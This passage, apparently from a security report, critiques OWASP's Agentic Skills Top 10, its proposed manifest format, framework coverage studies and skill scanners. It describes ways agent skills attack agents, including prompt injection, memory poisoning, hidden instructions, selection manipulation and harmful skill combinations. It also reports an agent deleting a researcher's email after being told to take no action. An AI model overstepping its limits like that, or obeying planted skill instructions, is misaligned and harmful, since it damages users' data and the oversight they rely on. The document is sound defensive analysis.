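
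### Over-privileged skills and insecure metadata

A skill is over-privileged if it has broader permissions than its stated job requires. OWASP attributes this to platforms that have no system for declaring permissions, or to users who accept whatever a skill requests. Neither cause requires a malicious publisher. A skill published in good faith but with too much access becomes dangerous once a prompt injection takes control of it.

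OWASP illustrates this with a skill that is allowed to run SELECT queries, which only read a database, until an injection leads it to run DELETE. OWASP explains that permissions are checked when the agent calls a tool, without regard to intent. But if the skill's database account can only read, the database will refuse the DELETE whatever the agent intends. The attack works only when somebody has given the skill an account that can do more than read, which is the fault AST03 describes. An auditor should therefore inspect the skill's actual credentials as well as the wording of SKILL.md.

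The main mitigation is a manifest that declares the files, network access, shell access and tools the skill needs. OWASP says the agent must enforce the manifest while the skill runs. It also recommends separate credentials for each skill, extra review for any skill that would change the agent's identity files, and a sandbox test that compares the manifest with the skill's behaviour.

In one of OWASP's cases under AST03, Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted a large amount of email before anyone stopped it. OWASP doesn't mention a third-party skill, so the case is better evidence for limits on agents than for a claim about over-privileged skills.

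AST04 concerns the fields that describe a skill, such as its name, author and permissions. Publishers control this text, and users rely on it when deciding what to install. Attackers can impersonate a brand, understate the permissions or hide instructions in invisible characters. OWASP cites a malicious "Google" skill that passed casual inspection because its name and description looked professional. A false description can also lead the agent to load the skill for the wrong tasks.

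An auditor can use a program to detect some of these risks, such as invisible characters or a script that contacts the internet although the publisher declared no network access in the metadata. But to check whether a publisher really represents Google, the auditor needs evidence from outside the skill's folder.

### Update drift

AST07 covers two opposite failures. A company may never update a skill and so keep a known flaw, or its agent may install every update automatically, including a malicious one. OWASP's main mitigation is to pin each skill to a hash, so that the agent refuses any copy that differs from the approved one. Pinning also blocks security fixes, so OWASP advises companies to follow security advisories and have a person approve each update. This approval works only if the person has time to read the changes.

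The records to ask for are each installed skill's version, its hash and the date it was last verified. It also matters whether the agent updates skills by itself. OpenClaw can reload a skill as soon as its files change, so an agent may start following new instructions mid-session. OWASP recommends turning off automatic reloading in production.

The Medium rating is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating for AST01. A skill that turns malicious in its second version can do everything that one malicious from the start can, and it reaches people who already trust it. The June edition has no scoring rule that would explain the difference.

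Most of OWASP's evidence for AST07 is about late fixes to the agents themselves, such as a count of 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have exploited through known flaws. This is decent evidence that people patch slowly. OWASP also describes a plausible scenario for a hijacked skill update but gives no actual case.

### The other five entries

AST05, in the June edition, covers loaders that can run code while they read a skill's data files. Deserialization turns stored text into objects that a program can use, and some parsers execute commands in that text. The weakness is in the agent's loader, so an auditor would check which parser it uses and whether it reads untrusted files in a sandbox. OWASP cites a known parser weakness and skills that fetched malware during installation, but names no skill that attacked a parser in this way.

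AST05 appears to have a new meaning in version 1.0, covering instructions that a skill takes from an outside document, which the author can change after a review. An audit that reports an AST05 finding should therefore name the version, or readers may look for the wrong fault.

AST06 covers agents that run skills with full access to the machine. OpenClaw supports containers, but OWASP says most users never set them up. An auditor would check whether the sandbox is on and whether a skill can reach a file outside it. The auditor would also look for planted skills in a project's own folder, because OpenClaw gives skills in that folder priority over its built-in ones.

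AST08 covers scanners that miss harmful requests written in plain English because they search for known patterns. OWASP recommends combining pattern matching with an analysis of the skill's meaning and a test run in a sandbox, then rescanning as the tools improve. It also warns against relying solely on a scanner that is itself a skill.

Under AST09, OWASP describes companies that don't know which skills their staff have installed. An auditor would ask for the company's skill inventory and compare it with what is on the machines. A good spot check is to see whether a skill installed by someone who has left the company still runs with their credentials.

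AST10 covers security information that disappears when someone moves a skill to another platform. For example, a warning that the skill can destroy data is lost if the new platform has no field for it. OWASP has a browser tool that compares the manifests before and after a move and highlights what was lost or weakened. A company should also repeat its checks on the new platform, where the skill may have more access.

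### The Universal Skill Format

OWASP proposes to remedy AST10 with a standard manifest that would keep its meaning on every platform. The *Universal Skill Format v1.0* defines the fields below, along with ordinary ones such as name, version, author and change history.

| Field | What the publisher declares | What a machine can verify |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Exact files that the skill may read or write, and files it must not change | Whether the skill stays within the list when it runs |
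| Network allowlist | Domains that the skill may contact, with all others denied | Whether it tries to contact any other domain |
| Shell declaration | Whether the skill needs to run operating system commands | Whether it tries to run any |
| Risk tier | A rating from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive) | Only whether the rating clashes with the permissions |
| Scan status | The scanner, the date and the result | Only that the entry is complete, unless someone repeats the scan |
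| Signature | A cryptographic signature on the manifest | Whether the holder of a particular key signed it |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the whole package | Whether the package has changed |

A program can check only the hash and the signature from the files alone, and the rules for both need more detail. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* states that the content hash covers the complete package and the signature covers the manifest's own hash. The manifest contains both values and is presumably part of the package, so a program has to leave some lines out of the calculation. Otherwise, filling in the values would change the result. OWASP doesn't specify which lines to leave out, so two correctly written tools could disagree about an unchanged skill.

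The signature also needs a trustworthy key. In OWASP's example, the key is in the manifest next to the author's name, where an attacker could replace it with their own. The example also gives the author an identifier tied to a web domain, where a program could look up the key, but "author" is not a required field.

The file, network and shell fields restrict a skill only if an agent or operating system enforces them. In the example manifest, the skill may read and write one settings file and may not change SOUL.md, MEMORY.md or AGENTS.md, which hold the agent's identity, memory and standing instructions. OWASP intends this to protect those files by default, but a hostile publisher could omit the restriction from the manifest, so the agent should protect the files itself.

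The network allowlist improves on a yes-or-no network permission because it can limit a weather skill to its weather service. It doesn't control what the skill sends to a permitted domain, so a skill allowed to contact an email provider could still mail out private files.

OWASP's example manifest sets shell access to "false" but requires curl and jq, which are command-line programs. An agent could perhaps start them without a shell, but the specification doesn't cover this, and a user reading the manifest couldn't tell whether the skill runs commands.

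A skill's risk tier is its publisher's own assessment. OWASP says the tier would let companies apply policies without reviewing each skill, but a policy that automatically approved every L1 skill would let publishers approve their own skills. Software could reject obvious contradictions, such as a "safe" skill with unrestricted shell access, if OWASP defined which permissions belong in each tier. The specification does not define this.

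Scan status is similarly weak. A publisher can type "pass" without running a scanner, and OWASP's only validation rule for the field concerns the date format. Also, if the signature covers the whole manifest, a registry that rescans a skill can't update the result without invalidating the signature. It would be more useful for the scanner's operator to sign and publish the results separately.

A strictly enforced manifest could have stopped ClawHavoc's weather assistant, which needed to read the agent's stored credentials and contact an undeclared address. It would have done little against the main group of ClawHavoc skills, which persuaded users to install the malware themselves. Those skills could have declared no shell access, no network access and the lowest risk tier, and carried a valid signature from the attacker's own key.

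OWASP also words all its validation rules as recommendations, using "SHOULD", which in standards usually means advisable but not mandatory, so it's unclear what would make a skill fail.

### Overlapping categories

The ten entries describe different kinds of problems. A malicious skill is an attack, while excessive permissions are a property of a skill that may be benign. Weak isolation is a fault in the agent's setup. Poor scanning and a lack of governance are missing defences, which an attacker may never exploit.

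A single skill can fall under several entries. One of OWASP's cases is a skill that claims to summarise YouTube videos but depends on a package with a misspelt name, and that package installs a backdoor. OWASP uses the package as evidence for both AST02 (a compromised dependency) and AST05 (code that runs while the skill loads). An auditor could add AST01 because the skill does harm, AST06 if the agent had unrestricted access to the machine, AST07 if nobody pinned the package, and AST08 if the scanner read only the top-level files.

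The overlap between codes hardly matters for a checklist, because the codes prompt different people to check different things. The auditor reads the list of dependencies, the company pins their versions, and whoever runs the agent turns on the sandbox. Any of these steps might have prevented the damage, and the overlap only adds a little repeated work. The auditor does need to separate faults in the skill from faults outside it, such as a company's missing inventory.

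The overlap greatly affects counts, as it does with the general lists. One auditor might record the YouTube skill once, under AST02, while another might record it six times. Its severity could be Critical or Medium, depending on which code a report lists first. AST09 can't be counted per skill because it describes an organisation.

Auditors could give each finding one code for its cause and list missing defences separately. The YouTube skill would then count once, under AST02, with AST07 and AST08 noted as reasons nobody caught it. This would lose some detail, but different auditors could compare their totals.

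### Version and status

A citation of "version 1.0" should include a date, because it could mean either the March 2026 draft or the August release. In March, OWASP labelled the project's README "1.0" while also calling it a new project proposal. The June document was v0.5, and Adversa AI reports that version 1.0 was released in August.

The list is an OWASP incubator project, which means it is at an early stage. As of March, the project planned to apply for flagship status, OWASP's highest category, in the last quarter of 2026. OWASP's name gives the list considerable weight, but it is not a settled standard with formal requirements.

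Some of the tools around the Top 10 didn't exist when OWASP first described them. OWASP's *API Documentation* describes a service that would score skills and return scan results to other programs. In July, the page carried a warning that no version was running and that the web addresses and software packages were placeholders, so a vendor that advertised a score from the service that month could not have obtained one. Yet the page's change history lists an "initial release" in January and improved scoring in March.

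OWASP also has a ten-question self-assessment, the *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool*. OWASP says the results are for educational purposes and also need professional review, so a good result does not replace an audit.

### How good is the evidence?

OWASP cites a USENIX Security study by Liu and colleagues that is probably the best evidence for AST01, because it has a clear total and counts only confirmed cases. They examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. More than half of those came from a single cluster of publishers. The rate is far below the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, so neither figure should be taken as the rate for skills in general.

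Several of OWASP's other claims don't match their sources. The most important error is in AST08, where OWASP reports that pattern-matching scanners missed 13.4% of skills with critical issues. In Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026), 13.4% is the share of all audited skills that had critical issues, and pattern matching missed the "vast majority" of those.

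OWASP's March README correctly reports that 534 of 3,984 skills had critical issues. If pattern matching missed about 72 of those 534, as AST08 implies, it would be a fairly good method, but Snyk says it missed most of them. The mistake in AST08 weakens OWASP's own argument for more advanced scanning. Snyk's claim also needs some caution, because its post gives no exact figure for the "vast majority" and promotes Snyk's own scanner as the solution.

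AST08 also describes Skill Defender as ClawHub's original scanner and says that attackers used it to create false trust, but Snyk calls it a legitimate community project. Snyk's test found that a different scanner skill, SkillGuard, was malware. Skill Defender mistakenly cleared a harmful test skill and flagged itself as dangerous.

OWASP's own documents are also inconsistent. AST01 claims that all malicious skills in Snyk's research combined harmful code with harmful text, but AST08 describes a real malicious sample that used only text. The June edition reports that all 1,184 ClawHavoc skills share one control server, while the March README reports this for only 335.

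OWASP's description of skill formats is wrong and could mislead an auditor. The README lists skill.json as a format for Claude Code and manifest.json for two other coding tools, Cursor and Codex. Anthropic's published format for Claude requires SKILL.md, and *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* also describes skills for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as Markdown files. The June edition includes a sample "secure" Claude skill in JSON, with settings that require a signature and a sandbox. Those settings aren't part of the Agent Skills format, so copying them into a skill probably wouldn't protect anyone.

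The same error affects the case for AST10. OWASP argues that no universal skill format exists, but many agents already support the Agent Skills format. One of OWASP's own examples is a fake skill whose single SKILL.md works in both OpenClaw and Google's Gemini CLI. The platforms do lack shared security metadata, and OWASP has a good case on that narrower point.

Finally, the skills list's cross-mappings to OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications are unreliable. One risk in that Top 10 is excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The skills list labels this risk LLM08 under AST06, but LLM09 under AST03 and AST09. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the Top 10, so neither label matches that edition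 or the one before it.

The skills list labels supply chain risk LLM03, which was correct for 2025 but is now out of date. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives a 2026 order in which excessive agency is third and supply chain comes after it. A company that matched findings by number would file an AST02 problem as excessive agency, so it should match them by name.

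All ten entries map to MAESTRO's security and compliance layer, so that label doesn't distinguish between them. None maps to the data operations layer, although OWASP's scenarios include a skill that poisons the agent's memory. The June edition also doesn't map each entry to ASI01 to ASI10, the OWASP list that an agent auditor is most likely to have used already.

The categories are still useful despite these errors. A skill with shell access it doesn't need is a risk even if OWASP gives the wrong number for excessive agency. The errors are a reason to take vetting questions from the list but statistics from the original research.

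### Who uses the list

Companies have started to build on the categories. *OWASP / Skills Top 10*, a framework from the AI assessment company LatticeFlow AI, turns the list into 10 risks and 26 controls. This is closer to what auditors need, because they can check whether a control is in place. The framework also repeats the list's incorrect claim that Claude Code skills use skill.json, which shows how an error in the list can spread to frameworks based on it.

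Akto's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* matches the list to a security product. To address update drift (AST07), Akto says it rechecks skills about every six hours, though a malicious update could be active for most of that time before the next check.

The Cloud Security Alliance uses AST02 and AST03 as labels in its guidance. It also repeats the figure of 1,184 malicious skills and the claim that five of ClawHub's seven most downloaded skills were malware. Both appear in OWASP's list, and the repetition is not by itself a second confirmation.

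All three have adopted the categories, which is easy to do, but the Universal Skill Format is harder to adopt. OWASP aimed for at least two major registries to implement it. Registries would have to change what they accept, and agents would have to enforce permissions they currently ignore. Publishers would also have to fill in the fields, and they would have little reason to do so until a registry rejected skills without them.

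## How much of the threat space the frameworks cover

Coverage is the share of threats on a given list that a framework or tool addresses. A product with a feature for each of OWASP's ten skill risks therefore has 100% coverage of OWASP's list, even if it doesn't address threats missing from the list.

The list of threats used to measure a framework's coverage can determine the result. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes threats to add to OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems, in a table that marks them as not covered or only partly covered. The table is a reasonable argument for adding those threats, but it can't be used to measure OWASP's coverage. The figure would be close to zero because the threats were chosen for being missing from the guide.

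Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail, so a coverage figure only measures how much of a particular list a framework addresses. To interpret the figure, a reader has to know who wrote the list and how much a framework had to include about a threat for that threat to count as covered.

### The 193-threat study

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share work, memory and tools. They belong to Crew Scaler, an organisation with a pending application for US non-profit status, and wrote the study in response to a request for information from NIST.

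The team began with an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. A generative AI model then went through it part by part and proposed threats. It had to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates in twelve domains. One reviewer, an NVIDIA-certified specialist in AI agents, checked them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, but the method section doesn't explain how the team got from 1,700 to 193.

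Many items group several narrower threats. For example, one item about gaps in what users can see covers six threats, including an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a production database directly.

Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate, indirect coverage, and a 3 means direct, specific mitigation. Scores of 2 and 3 count as coverage. The scale has no zero, so a framework that never mentions a threat gets the same score as one that gives minimal guidance on it.

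The study required 3,088 judgements (16 frameworks times 193 items). Nguyen and colleagues write only that "we" scored the frameworks, without naming the scorers or reporting how often two scorers agreed. The abstract describes the scoring as the fourth phase of the method, but in the method section the fourth phase is a literature survey that was still under way. The headline figures depend on the line between "minimal" and "moderate, indirect" guidance, which is vague.

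### The scores in numbers of items

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3%. The table converts the main percentages into items.

| Framework | Coverage | Items covered, of 193 | Items with direct, specific mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 126 | 28 |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI (CDAO) | 62.2% | 120 | 9 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services authors | 62.2% | 120 | 6 |
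| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 102 | 19 |
| ENISA (EU cybersecurity agency) framework | 50.8% | 98 | 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | 94 | 10 |
| US Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 6.2% | 12 | 0 |

OWASP's documents cover 126 of the 193 listed threats, but give only indirect guidance on 98 of those. They give very little guidance on the other 67. If only direct and specific mitigation counted, OWASP's coverage would be 14.5%, and MITRE ATLAS would move from fourth place to second because it describes fewer of the threats but more of them in detail.

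The arithmetic is mostly consistent. The nine categories add up to 193, and average scores calculated from the item counts for the top three frameworks match the published ones. But a passage on a US Defense Department strategy refers to 174 threat categories, with no explanation for the difference.

The abstract also contains the claim that no framework covers more than half of any single category. This can't be right, because a framework that covers 126 of 193 items must cover more than half of at least one category. The intended claim may be that no category averages as high as 1.6 across the 16 frameworks.

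The categories vary a lot in size:

| Category | Items | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and MITRE (tied) | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE | 2.09 |
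| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE | 2.06 |

The least covered category is non-determinism, a model's tendency to behave differently when given the same task again. It averages 1.231 across all the frameworks. Data leakage is next at 1.340, followed by trust exploitation at 1.369. Memory poisoning has the highest average, at 1.578.

Five items scored 1 under every framework. Three concern specialised planning algorithms, and one concerns attacks on efficiency and resource limits. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", doesn't specify a threat, so it's hard to see how any framework could have covered it.

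### What the figures mean for skills

Nguyen and colleagues scored OWASP's coverage of threats that arise when agents work together at 65%. That score doesn't measure how much of the risk from skills OWASP covers, because most attacks through skills need only one agent. The password stealer in ClawHavoc, for example, needed one user and one set of instructions. Some of the 193 items also apply to skills, such as poisoned memory and users who approve requests without reading them, but the study doesn't report a separate score for those.

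The list behind NIST's 48.7% is also unfair to NIST, because the prompts were meant to exclude findings that NIST's publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework itself, had already addressed. The table of proposed additions to OWASP's guide has a more severe version of the same problem.

Every item counts equally, so injection, with seven items (3.6% of the list), barely affects the total. If OWASP had not covered injection at all, its coverage would have fallen to about 62% at worst, still in the top three. But a framework with that gap would be nearly useless for vetting skills, where a hostile instruction may be the entire attack. Data leakage has almost five times as many items as injection, and some of its weakest areas are leaks through GPU memory and load balancer traffic, which a skill reviewer would rarely examine.

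Nor do the scores belong to quite the documents that a skill auditor would use:

- **OWASP.** The 65.3% is for a suite of five documents, including developer controls and a threat modelling method. An auditor who uses only the ten categories ASI01 to ASI10 can't claim that figure.
- **MITRE ATLAS.** The study describes a version with 14 tactics and the additions of spring 2025. MITRE has since added tactics and, in July 2026, an entry on poisoned instructions that covers skills.
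- **NIST.** The 48.7% combines the framework with NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, which supplies the named attacks in the best-covered areas. A company that follows only the framework probably gets less.

Finally, the study measures what the documents contain, not whether auditors carry out the checks they recommend. A document can also cover a threat that is very hard to detect. OWASP's skills list clearly covers hostile instructions in SKILL.md, so it would get credit for them in almost any coverage study. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes the same threat as an open problem, because nobody has a reliable way to tell such instructions from legitimate ones.

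The study is still decent evidence that much of the guidance in these frameworks is indirect, since even the leading framework has direct mitigations for only 28 items. The weak result for non-determinism also matters for skills, because if an agent can follow the same skill differently each time, one clean run in a sandbox is weak evidence that the skill is safe.

### OWASP's lists and the academic taxonomies

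Researchhave published several threat lists specifically for skills, and these are a better basis for measuring coverage. Li and colleagues list 19 scenarios in seven categories. They searched research papers, vulnerability records and vendor reports for known attacks, then examined the design of the skill format to identify what an attacker could do at each point. They label each scenario by the strength of its evidence, which separates real attacks from possible ones. Eleven of the 19 appear in at least one of the seven incidents they analysed.

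They also label how hard each scenario is to fix. Nine can be mitigated without changing the skill specification, eight need a change to it, and two remain open.

The table compares their categories with the closest entries in OWASP's two lists, going by the definitions.

| Academic category | What it includes | General list | Skills list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Lookalike names, inflated ratings, hijacked repositories | ASI04 | AST01, AST02 |
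| Consent abuse | Approval that covers more than the user realised, or a later version | ASI03, ASI09 | AST03, AST07 |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions in the skill or in content it fetches | ASI01 | AST01 |
| Code execution | Malicious scripts, swapped dependencies, downloaded code | ASI05 | AST01, AST02, AST06 |
| Data exfiltration | Theft of credentials or source code | ASI02, ASI03 | AST01, AST03 |
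| Persistence | Changes to the agent's memory or configuration | ASI06 | AST01 |
| Multi-agent propagation | Instructions that spread from one agent to others | ASI07, ASI08 | No clear match |

The skills list has good coverage, but much of it comes from one entry, AST01. That entry covers anything a malicious publisher does, so it is the closest match, or one of the closest, for five of the seven categories. An auditor who records "AST01" hasn't said whether the skill steals passwords, rewrites the agent's memory or does something else. The academic categories describe the attack more precisely.

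The general list has entries for memory poisoning and for attacks that spread between agents, but the skills list has neither. An auditor whose company runs several connected agents therefore needs both lists.

Li and colleagues' taxonomy, in turn, has no category for poor scanning (AST08) or missing governance (AST09), because it lists attacks and these are weaknesses in a defence. A company that used only this taxonomy might never check whether it has an inventory of its skills.

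Even specialists can easily mix up the names in OWASP's general and skills lists. Li and colleagues write that the skills list classifies excessive approval as "identity and privilege abuse", but that is the name of ASI03 in the general list. The closest entry in the skills list is AST03, Over-Privileged Skills.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) has a shorter taxonomy based on weaknesses found in published skills. Its 14 patterns fall into four categories: prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply chain risks. All four have an obvious place in OWASP's skills list, partly because the patterns, like OWASP's first four entries, describe what a reviewer can find inside one skill.

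A coverage score that weights all threats equally does not reflect how common or how harmful each one is. In the study's sample of 1,218 skills, 156 had dependencies without fixed versions and 127 had scripts that collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Only 23 had instructions to override the user or the agent's rules. Weighting the score by frequency would favour a framework that is strong on dependencies, while weighting it by harm might well favour one that is strong on hostile instructions.

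### Harmful combinations of skills

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) classifies threats by the stage at which they arise, from writing a skill to updating it. Its list includes "unsafe composition", in which an agent combines individually harmless skills into a harmful series of steps. For example, one skill might save a weekly summary of customer records in a folder, while another publishes that folder's contents on a public website. An agent that used both would publish customer data, even though each skill does what its description says.

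Neither OWASP list clearly names the risk of two skills that are safe alone but harmful together. ASI02 comes close by covering unsafe use of a legitimate tool, and ASI08 covers errors that spread, but here nothing has gone wrong in either skill. AST03 has the auditor compare each permission with the purpose of one skill, so both skills would pass. Li and colleagues' 19 scenarios don't include this risk either. Researchers are studying it, though. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) deals with "composite" vulnerabilities in skills and cites two other studies from this year on the same problem.

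Ordinary permission rules don't solve the problem. Under the rule that Badhe and colleagues propose in their survey, a skill may activate only if the situation permits all of its tools. If skills a and b both satisfy the rule in the same situation, so does the combination:

T_a ⊆ T_permitted and T_b ⊆ T_permitted ⟹ T_a ∪ T_b ⊆ T_permitted

The rule checks which tools the agent may use, but the harm comes from where the data goes between them.

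The number of combinations also limits what a registry can check. A user with 20 skills has 190 pairs to check, which is tedious but possible. ClawHub's 67,000 skills make more than two billion pairs, not counting larger groups. The user or company that installs the skills can check them together much more easily, because it knows which ones it has.

### Manipulating the agent's choice of skill

An attacker whose skill is on a registry still needs agents to use it. Badhe and Tiwari divide this into retrieval, where a search produces a shortlist of skills for a task, and selection, where the agent picks one. The attacker can fill a description with popular search terms, publish many near-copies of one skill, or falsely claim certification. Li and colleagues include a related scenario in which attackers inflate download counts and ratings. They note that a description written to look relevant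 can influence an agent much as a high rating influences a person.

AST04 is the closest OWASP entry to an attack in which a skill's description is written to make the agent choose it over every competitor. It covers false names, descriptions and permissions, but a description used in this attack can be accurate. ASI01 doesn't quite fit, because the agent is still trying to do what the user asked, although it uses the attacker's skill. ASI09 covers deceptive output that persuades a person, but this attack targets the agent.

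An auditor who examines one skill at a time could easily miss this, because the result depends on which other skills are installed. The auditor can test for it by installing the new skill alongside the existing ones, giving the agent ordinary tasks, and checking whether it chooses the new skill when another is meant to do the job.

### Ignored restrictions and surviving copies

Two of Li and colleagues' other scenarios fit OWASP's lists only loosely. In one, an author restricts the tools a skill may use, but some agents ignore the restriction. Claude Code follows the skill's tool list when it authorises tool use, while the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A reviewer could test the skill in Claude Code and approve it for agents built with the SDK, where the restriction has no effect. AST10 covers security information lost when somebody converts a skill for another platform,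 but here the file hasn't changed.

In the other scenario, copies of a malicious skill remain in use after a registry removes the original. The skill format has no way to send a recall to machines that already have a copy. OWASP's advice to keep an inventory (AST09) would help a company find its copies, but only after someone has told the company to look for them.

### No measured figure for the skills list

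No published study appears to have measured what percentage of the threat space OWASP's skills list covers, so any vendor that quotes a figure should be able to explain how it calculated it.

By a rough calculation, the skills list's coverage could range from 67% to 100%, depending on the threat list and the scorer. The skills list has no clear place for three of Li and colleagues' 19 scenarios (inflated ratings, surviving copies and attacks that spread between agents), so it covers 84% of them. A stricter scorer who also rejected the match for ignored restrictions would get 79%. Coverage would be 100% against the four categories in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. It would be 67% against Badhe and Tiwari's six stages if the scorer decided that AST04 doesn't cover retrieval or selection.

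Even the 67% figure doesn't reflect every gap. The skills list has plenty on execution, so a scorer would count that stage as covered even though unsafe composition, which is part of it, is missing. Scoring against a finer list would show the gap, but whoever wrote that list would have to decide how many kinds of unsafe composition to count.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which cites version 1.0, notes that OWASP's repository and whitepaper have diverged. Even researchers who settle on that version would have to choose which of the two texts to score.

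## How scanners turn threat categories into verdicts

The categories in a threat taxonomy are usually too general for a program to search for. OWASP's "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), for example, covers agents that depart from their goals and act on their own. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, an open-source scanner for skills, reduces this to two patterns that a program can find in a folder of files: a skill that changes its own code or configuration, and a skill that sets up unauthorised scheduled jobs or startup scripts. An agent that hides its actions or colludes with other agents matches neither pattern, so a clean result for "rogue agent" covers much less than OWASP's category.

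A scanner needs a rule for turning its findings into a verdict. Some scanners add up points, some block the skill if any finding is serious, and some leave the decision to a language model.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it observes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware reputation | Files and web addresses that security companies already know | Excessive access and hostile requests in plain English |
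| Static rules | Patterns in text and code, such as a command that deletes files | Whether the skill has a good reason for the pattern |
| Language model | How the instructions fit the skill's purpose and access | What happens when the skill runs |
| Sandbox | The files, programs and network connections that the skill uses in a test | Anything the agent doesn't do during the test |

ClawHub gets its reputation evidence from VirusTotal, which checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines and with services that rate web addresses. This works well for known malware, but a new script on a new server has no reputation yet.

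Static rules look for predefined patterns. In Koc and colleagues' data, ClawHub's static rules most often found dangerous commands (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials from the environment (1,298) and passwords or keys left in the files (1,219). Rules are fast and give the same answer every time. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, recommends them for known components with known flaws, where they produce almost no false alarms. Skills are harder to check this way, because only eight of the 16 types of attack through skills listed in *SkillsMetric* (Zhang, 2026) are at the level of code, while four concern the system and four the meaning of the text.

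A language model can judge meaning, and Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, gives a model its detection criteria in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues call this method "Prompt-as-Rule". To check for OWASP's AST03 (Over-Privileged Skills), an auditor could ask the model whether the skill uses any access that its description doesn't explain. The model has to read the skill to answer, and a hostile skill may contain instructions aimed at the model. Yang and colleagues therefore treat everything in the skill as untrusted, and NVIDIA adds protections to SkillSpector's prompt for the same reason.

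Some scanners use a model only to decide what a person should read. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores a skill's Markdown before use and sends high-scoring skills to human review. It doesn't cover harmful behaviour that is only in a bundled script.

Sandboxing is much older than agent skills. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, the Hulk system ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014, and SkillExplorer ran 30,801 voice assistant skills in 2020. Because running a skill is slow, researchers usually select candidates first. Liu and colleagues, whose study OWASP cites, ran only the 4,287 skills that static checks had marked as suspicious, about 4% of their collection. They gave those skills decoy credentials and recorded their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious, which is probably an undercount because they never ran the skills that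 passed the static checks.

### ClawHub's pipeline

ClawHub's automated checks belong to a pipeline that Koc and colleagues divide into four steps:

1. **Scan.** VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and SkillSpector each examine the skill.
2. **Evaluate.** ClawScan combines the three results with the skill's provenance, its metadata and information from ClawHub's moderation. It gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, along with its confidence.
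3. **Skill card.** ClawScan also produces a skill card, which documents the skill much as a "model card" documents an AI model.
4. **Sign.** ClawHub would add a signature before listing the skill. In May 2026 this step was only a proposal, and ClawHub doesn't appear to have announced it since.

NVIDIA designed SkillSpector to scan every file in a skill, but ClawHub uses it mainly to assess the instructions, declared capabilities and metadata. Used this way, SkillSpector can miss problems in bundled code, for which ClawHub relies more on VirusTotal and the static rules.

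ClawScan doesn't count how many scanners raised an alarm. A language model makes the decision, and for 99.6% of the skills in the dataset that model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, 50 had no positive result from any scanner, so the verdict came from the other information. Koc and colleagues' examples show how it can weigh the evidence:

| Skill | Evidence | Verdict |
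|---|---|---|
| granola | SkillSpector's maximum score of 100; the skill copies meeting notes to local files using the user's login, and says so | Clean |
| roku | A genuine TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer, with poorly disclosed ways to send it commands | Suspicious |
| agent-tinman | A VirusTotal detection and text telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions | Suspicious, pending human review |
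| browse | Openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection | Malicious |

The granola skill is powerful but discloses what it does, so ClawScan treats SkillSpector's warning as information for the user. The browse skill may not harm the person who installs it. ClawScan's "malicious" label therefore includes tools that ClawHub refuses to distribute because of what they would do to others, so it doesn't always mean that a skill contains malware.

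A "suspicious" verdict means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it. ClawScan gave this verdict to 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of the dataset, which leaves users with a lot of reviewing.

To judge how a category of finding relates to the verdict, one needs to know how common it is among clean and suspicious skills. SkillSpector reported data exfiltration in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious skills, so the finding points slightly towards suspicion. Koc and colleagues note that the raw count is higher for clean skills (1,196 versus 996) and explain that much data transfer is legitimate, but there are also many more clean skills. Dangerous code execution is a much stronger sign, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious skills.

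### SkillSpector's patterns and points

NVIDIA's May 2026 description of SkillSpector lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. The table groups the categories by subject, with the number of patterns in brackets.

| Subject | Categories | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| What the text tells the agent | Prompt injection (5), system prompt leakage (3), memory poisoning (3), output handling (3), trigger abuse (3) | A trigger so broad that it matches common words |
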